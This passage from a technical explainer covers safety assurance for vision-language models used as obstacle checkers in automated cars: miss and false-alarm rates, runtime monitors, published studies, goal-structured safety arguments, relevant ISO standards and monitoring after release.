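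Finally, developers can limit what the VLM's output may trigger. They might let the VLM slow the car gently but require confirmation from another sensor before the car brakes hard. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce such a limit. Feakins and colleagues cite a comparison of plain-text guardrails to "a fox guarding the henhouse", and a limit written only in the prompt does rely on the model it is meant to restrain.

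### A second opinion or the only one

The evidence required for a VLM depends on its role. If it is the car's only source of obstacle reports, a miss can lead directly to hazardous behaviour, so the VLM's weakness is a single-point functional insufficiency. If it checks a conventional detector, its misses matter only when the detector misses the same obstacle.

| | VLM as sole perception | VLM as checker |
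|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacles | Miss rate over all encounters | Miss rate where the detector has also missed |
| False alarms | Rate over all driving | Rate over all driving, on top of the detector's own |
| Position | Precise enough to plan a path | May be coarse if the car only slows down |
| "Cannot tell" | The car must slow or hand over | The car can rely on the detector, at higher risk |
| Independence | Not applicable | Evidence that the two rarely fail together |

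The earlier illustrative limit for low sun was a hazardous miss in at most one encounter in 1,000. If the VLM is the only perception system, it must meet this limit by itself. When it checks a detector instead, the two share the limit, so if the detector misses 2% of obstacles, the VLM may miss up to 5% of those. The 5% limit is much looser, but it applies to what are probably the hardest scenes for any camera, so the VLM's average miss rate is weak evidence of whether it meets that limit.

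The checker role doesn't reduce the driving needed either. To support the 5% limit with 95% confidence, the VLM has to catch all of about 59 obstacles that the detector missed. If the detector misses 2% of obstacles, collecting those 59 takes about 2,950 encounters, almost as many as the 3,000 needed for sole perception. The carmaker saves driving later, when it can replay the 59 stored cases each time the VLM changes, provided nobody has used them to tune it.

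Using one VLM to check another gives up much of the independence, and the self-check described earlier accepted too few answers to be useful.

### When the checker is wrong

To prevent a collision, a checker must be able to affect the car's motion, so its false alarms can affect it too. Yang and Wang (2025) warn in *Taming Silent Failures* that a false alarm can create a hazard by making a car brake suddenly on a clear highway.

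A VLM that answers twice a second produces 7,200 answers an hour. If one answer in 10,000 reports an obstacle that isn't there, and the car brakes hard each time, it will brake needlessly about every 83 minutes. The emergency-braking example discussed earlier allowed one needless braking per 2 million kilometres. At 15 m/s, the VLM gives about 267 million answers over that distance, so its false alarm rate would have to be below one in 267 million to meet that limit.

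Limiting the VLM's authority makes the requirement more realistic. Suppose the VLM reports an obstacle 50 metres ahead of a car at 15 m/s, and the system waits one second for confirmation before braking normally at 4 m/s². With the usual 0.5-second delay and no braking during the wait, the car hits the obstacle at about 8 km/h. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² while it waits, it stops about 7 metres short. A false report then slows the car by only 2 m/s. The confirmation should come from another sensor, because the VLM is likely to repeat its error.

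Yang and Wang's own monitor, FAME, does not use a second model. Engineers write a rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time, and software turns the rule into a small checking program. In Yang and Wang's test, the rule required a detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

Yang and Wang ran a YOLOv4 detector in CARLA through 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and FAME flagged 29 of those 31. In one, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and FAME detected that a tracked person had vanished without leaving the area. FAME raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of runs.

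In the two runs that FAME missed, the detector had misclassified the pedestrian, for example as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule against this, but their rule refers to the object's true identity, which is available in the simulator but not in a real car. A consistency rule can catch an obstacle that disappears from the detector's output, but not one that the detector never reported as an obstacle.

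### Monitoring for unfamiliar images

Another approach is to check whether the current image resembles those for which the carmaker has evidence. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests monitors of this kind built on vision foundation models, which are large image models trained on broad data.

1. A frozen foundation model converts each image in the perception system's training set into a feature vector, a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers depending on the model.
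2. A second model learns how densely these vectors fill each region of the feature space.
3. While the car drives, the foundation model converts each new camera image in the same way, and the second model calculates the density at that point.
4. The monitor flags the image if the density is below a threshold.

The best results came from a normalising flow, a neural network g that reversibly transforms the feature vectors f so that they follow a standard bell-shaped distribution N. The density is

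log p(f) = log N(g(f)) + log |det J(f)|

where the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around f.

The monitor was fitted to Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving images, and its threshold was set so that 95% of new Cityscapes images passed. The table shows how many unfamiliar images also passed. The monitor's features come only from the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions.

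| Unfamiliar images | Share passed as normal |
|---|---|
| Real hazards lying on the road | 16% |
| Objects inserted by software | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Real fog | 8% |
| Real night | 2% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |

The best of seven established methods passed 43% on the real road hazards, so this is a clear improvement. The result for inserted objects may be much better partly because the editing left traces in the images. The weather images come from different streets and a different camera, and the monitor may have reacted to those differences as well as to the weather.

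The threshold also flags 5% of normal images. At ten images a second, this produces a false flag every two seconds on average, far too often for each flag to trigger braking. The carmaker could lower the threshold, but more hazards would then pass. It could also wait until many images in a row look unfamiliar. That is reasonable for fog or snow, but an obstacle 50 metres ahead leaves no time to wait.

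A perception system can also interpret an unfamiliar image correctly. Keser and colleagues tested this on Indian roads with a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Its average overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6% to 49.4% when they kept only the most familiar quarter of the images. The monitor therefore provides some information about errors, but discarding three quarters of the images for this gain would make a car hard to drive.

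A carmaker that lacks access to a purchased VLM's training images could fit such a monitor to the images it used to test the VLM. A flag would then mean that the car has left the conditions covered by the safety evidence, which is arguably more useful. However, if the monitor and the VLM have similar image encoders, the same small obstacle may barely affect either encoder's output.

### Monitoring for inappropriate actions

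Some scenes contain only familiar objects but still require unusual behaviour. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign printed on a billboard and stop for a fire hose across the lane, even though the hose resembles flat debris. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage monitor that checks whether a car's action fits such a scene.

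In the first stage, a VLM views up to 2.5 seconds of video that ends before the car's decisive action, then chooses whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The prompt includes a reminder to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them. In the second stage, the VLM receives a short description of how the car moved and compares it with the chosen action. If the VLM chose to continue past the billboard and the car stopped, the monitor reports an anomaly.

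The comparison rule treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so the monitor can't detect a car that should have slowed but kept its speed. Once the first stage had produced an expected action, the VLM applied the rule correctly in 180 of 181 cases. A few lines of code could apply the rule instead.

Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor on 235 generated clips and compared it with the same VLM judging the whole video in one step.

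| | One step | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Anomalies caught | 59 of 110 | 85 of 110 |
| False alarms | 9 of 125 | 15 of 125 |

The more serious errors are harder to catch. Adejumo and colleagues separate their results by type of anomaly only for a variant in which people had marked when each decision occurred. That variant caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to an atypical hazard. The method itself causes this weakness, because if the VLM doesn't recognise the fire hose as a reason to stop, the expected behaviour is to continue, and a car that drives over the hose passes the check.

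These results may also overstate the monitor's performance. The prompt's reminder about pictures was chosen by testing more than 30 wordings on the same 235 clips. In a related experiment, a fine-tuned version reached 93.6% when its training data included other versions of the test scenes, but at most 73.6% when it did not. All the footage was generated, so the results don't show how the monitor would perform on real roads.

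The monitor is also much too slow for a car. The variant with marked decision times took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. A car at 15 m/s travels about 700 metres in that time. In any case, Adejumo and colleagues check an action the car has already taken.

A monitor like this could be more useful for reviewing recorded drives. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows inappropriate behaviour. At the measured rates, reviewers would watch about 156 flagged clips for each real anomaly, instead of 1,000 unsorted ones. They would still need to sample the unflagged clips for anomalies the monitor missed, such as the fire hoses.

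### How to set out a safety argument

A safety argument connects evidence like this to a claim that reviewers can challenge. Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a common way to draw one. Its main elements are:

- a goal, which is a claim such as "The checker answers in time"
- a context, which states the conditions for the claim, such as daylight and speeds up to 15 m/s
- a strategy, which explains how several smaller goals together support a larger one
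- a solution, which is an item of evidence such as a timing log

The result is a tree with the overall safety claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Authors can mark a goal as undeveloped if they haven't yet supported it.

A neat GSN diagram can still contain a bad argument. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that some teams use it only to document decisions they have already made. Their framework builds on Assurance 2.0, which adds "defeaters" to the diagram. A defeater is an explicit doubt about a claim, which the safety team must either answer or accept as residual risk.

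Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the context of an assurance argument for AI, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and the evaluation of the finished argument. The following clauses cover the activities that produce evidence: deriving requirements, choosing an architecture, managing data, and verification and validation. For a purchased VLM, there will be little evidence about the training data.

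Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose classifying evidence into seven families in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The table adds an example of each family for a VLM in a car.

| Family | Example for a VLM |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Miss rates in road tests |
| Mechanistic | A decoder that finds the obstacle in the model's internal activity |
| Comparative | Results for the VLM and a conventional detector on the same scenes |
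| Expert-driven | A review of the list of triggering conditions |
| Formal methods | A proof that the software always enforces the time limit |
| Operational or field data | Records from customers' cars |
| Model-based | Simulation results |

A mechanistic result can help explain a failure, as it did for Alpamayo-1.5, but the argument still needs a measured failure rate.

### Two published arguments

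Yu and colleagues developed RAISE, a method for building safety arguments for VLAs that take user instructions, and applied it to SimLingo. They began with a conventional hazard analysis of five functions, including processing camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, in nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they considered what would happen if a function failed and rated the risk.

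They then add "Safe Events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. These have no risk rating because the analysis assumes they are harmless. They matter because a car could avoid following dangerous instructions by rejecting every instruction, but it would then be useless.

The argument uses two reusable patterns for the same reason. The Reject Instruction pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation and has placeholders that analysts fill in for a particular system. A carmaker could use the same pair of claims for an obstacle checker, which has to react to obstacles and not react when the road is clear.

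The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its contexts include that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator and that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, so the argument supports no claim about a real car. Stating these contexts in the diagram is good practice because readers can see what would have to change before the argument is reused for a road vehicle. Perception gets much less attention than instructions, and Yu and colleagues leave patterns for inconsistent perception and uncertainty to future work.

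Feakins and colleagues also wrote a safety argument for the kind of voice-command system they tested and marked several parts of it as incomplete. It starts from one hazardous event, delayed steering, and considers two causes, latency and a mismatch between the model's behaviour and what people intend.

The goal on evaluation and fine-tuning is incomplete because the Talk2Drive tests produced consistent errors in the selected commands. The goal on a safety monitor is incomplete because it is unclear how such a monitor would work. The latency goals are incomplete because most of the models responded too slowly for safe steering. These gaps are a clear reason not to release the system, and they are what its developers would have to fix.

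### A worked argument for an obstacle checker

Suppose a carmaker uses a VLM to check a conventional stationary-obstacle detector on dry urban roads in daylight, at up to 15 m/s. The VLM can slow the car gently, but hard braking requires agreement from another sensor. The top claim, supported by six others, is that the detector and VLM together keep the risk from missed obstacles and needless braking below the acceptance criteria.

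| Claim | Supporting evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | Requirements derived from stopping distances, and borderline examples on which several people agree | Some hazards in the lane are not objects |
| Tests cover the known triggers | Miss rates for each condition on the worksheet and for pairs of conditions | One particular scene may fail every time |
| The unknown risk has an upper bound | About 3,000 randomly sampled encounters in which the detector and checker never both miss | The bound relies on an assumed probability of injury |
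| The simulator is valid for this use | Matched real and simulated scenes, compared failure by failure | It may reproduce the easy scenes but few of the failures |
| The monitor is effective | The share of the VLM's own misses that it flags, and its false alarm rate | The monitor and the VLM may miss the same things |
| Field data will reveal mistakes | A logging plan tried out on test cars | An obstacle that no component reports may leave no record |

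The specification is the most critical of these, because the tests, the simulation and the monitor all rely on its definition of an obstacle. The earlier requirement covers any object in the lane that the car cannot safely drive over. Deep water is not obviously an object, so a VLM could answer "clear" in front of a flooded underpass and still meet the requirement.

The 2019 ISO specification has a rule related to the doubt about known triggers. It requires the probability of a hazardous event to be below its target and no scenario to be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. Its example is a structure that always makes an emergency braking system brake excessively. A mural that the VLM misinterprets on every pass may barely change the fleet's average, but people who live on that street would face the problem every day. Testers should therefore report the worst scenes as well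 as the average.

Accident data for similar situations would best address the doubt about the assumed probability of injury. The carmaker can drop the simulator claim if its real tests are sufficient.

To support the monitor claim, testers have to run the monitor on scenes where they already know whether the VLM was right. Suppose the VLM misses 12 of 400 obstacles and the monitor flags 9 of those misses. The measured detection rate is 75%, but with only 12 misses the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. If a VLM rarely fails, testers get little evidence about its monitor unless they deliberately collect more failures. If the monitor also flags 20 of the 388 obstacles that the VLM reported correctly, its false alarm rate is about 5%.

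Even good evidence for each claim can leave considerable doubt about the whole argument. If each of the six claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. Some mistakes would damage the argument less than others. The road encounters would still be valid evidence if the simulator proved invalid, but they may have tested for the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

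This argument is easier to support than one for a system that relies only on a VLM for perception, mainly because the checker's false alarms have limited consequences and the detector keeps working when the VLM abstains. It still requires evidence that the detector and the VLM rarely miss the same obstacle.

### After release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, covers field monitoring. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this monitoring includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate.

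Field monitoring has to look for unsafe behaviour as well as component faults. Adejumo and colleagues report that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in 2026 because their automated driving software might let them drive onto a flooded road. They treat such failures as unsafe behaviour without a component fault. They also cite a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an automated vehicle in Austin, Texas, that passed a school bus that was picking up pupils.

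A carmaker with a similar flood incident would first have to find where the failure arose. The perception component may have reported water as ordinary road, the planner may have failed to respond to a correct report, or the specification may never have defined how much water is too much. In the last case, more training images would not help until someone set a limit. Flooding would then move from the unknown hazardous scenarios to the known ones, and the carmaker would have to review the specification claim.

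*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example of manual monitoring, in which a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet. In these manoeuvres, a car that can't continue its trip brings itself to a safer state, for instance by stopping. The framework also reports that BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, is operating within expected norms. However, a team that reviews only minimal risk manoeuvres will not learn about obstacles that the car never reacted to.

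For the obstacle checker, each record should contain:

- the camera images, both as recorded and as resized for the VLM
- the exact prompt, model version and sampling settings
- the VLM's answer and how long it took
- the reports from the detector and the other sensors
- what the car and the driver did next

The cars should save such a record whenever the VLM and the detector disagree, the driver brakes unexpectedly or an answer arrives late. They should also save records at random moments, because the detector and the VLM may both miss an obstacle without any of these events occurring. People have to review the random records without seeing the VLM's answers.

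Safety performance indicators test the safety argument against the records. An indicator is a measured quantity with a limit, attached to a particular claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes their use under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, to check whether a safety argument still holds during operation.

Suppose the carmaker predicts one needless slowdown per 1,000 hours in its safety argument, and the fleet drives 20,000 hours a week. It should then expect about 20 needless slowdowns a week, and might reopen the analysis if it sees 30 or more. If the prediction is correct, chance alone will produce 30 or more in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. A lower limit would reveal a real problem sooner but cause more unnecessary reviews.

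*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists further reasons to update the argument, including new laws, standards and best practices, and safety mechanisms added after an incident. The main cases that apply to the obstacle checker are below.

| Event | Claims to review first |
|---|---|
| A new type of hazard in the field | Specification, known triggers, unknown risk |
| An indicator above its limit | The claim to which it belongs |
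| A new law or standard | Specification |
| A new camera or image size | Known triggers, unknown risk, simulator, monitor |
| A new model version | Known triggers, unknown risk, simulator, monitor |
| A reworded prompt | The same four, and the specification if the definition of an obstacle changes |

The 2019 specification gives a useful minimum for model updates. Developers retest each new release under every triggering condition that has produced potentially hazardous behaviour, and they may reduce the scope only with a proper rationale. For a VLM, having changed only sign recognition is a weak rationale, given the side effects of fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may also update its model outside the system owner's control. The carmaker's contract therefore has to fix the model version and leave time for retesting before any change.

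The carmaker can also run the new version in customers' cars for a while without letting it affect the driving. Reviewers can then examine the scenes where the old and new versions disagree, which takes far less work than reviewing every scene. They still need the random records, because an obstacle that both versions miss produces no disagreement.
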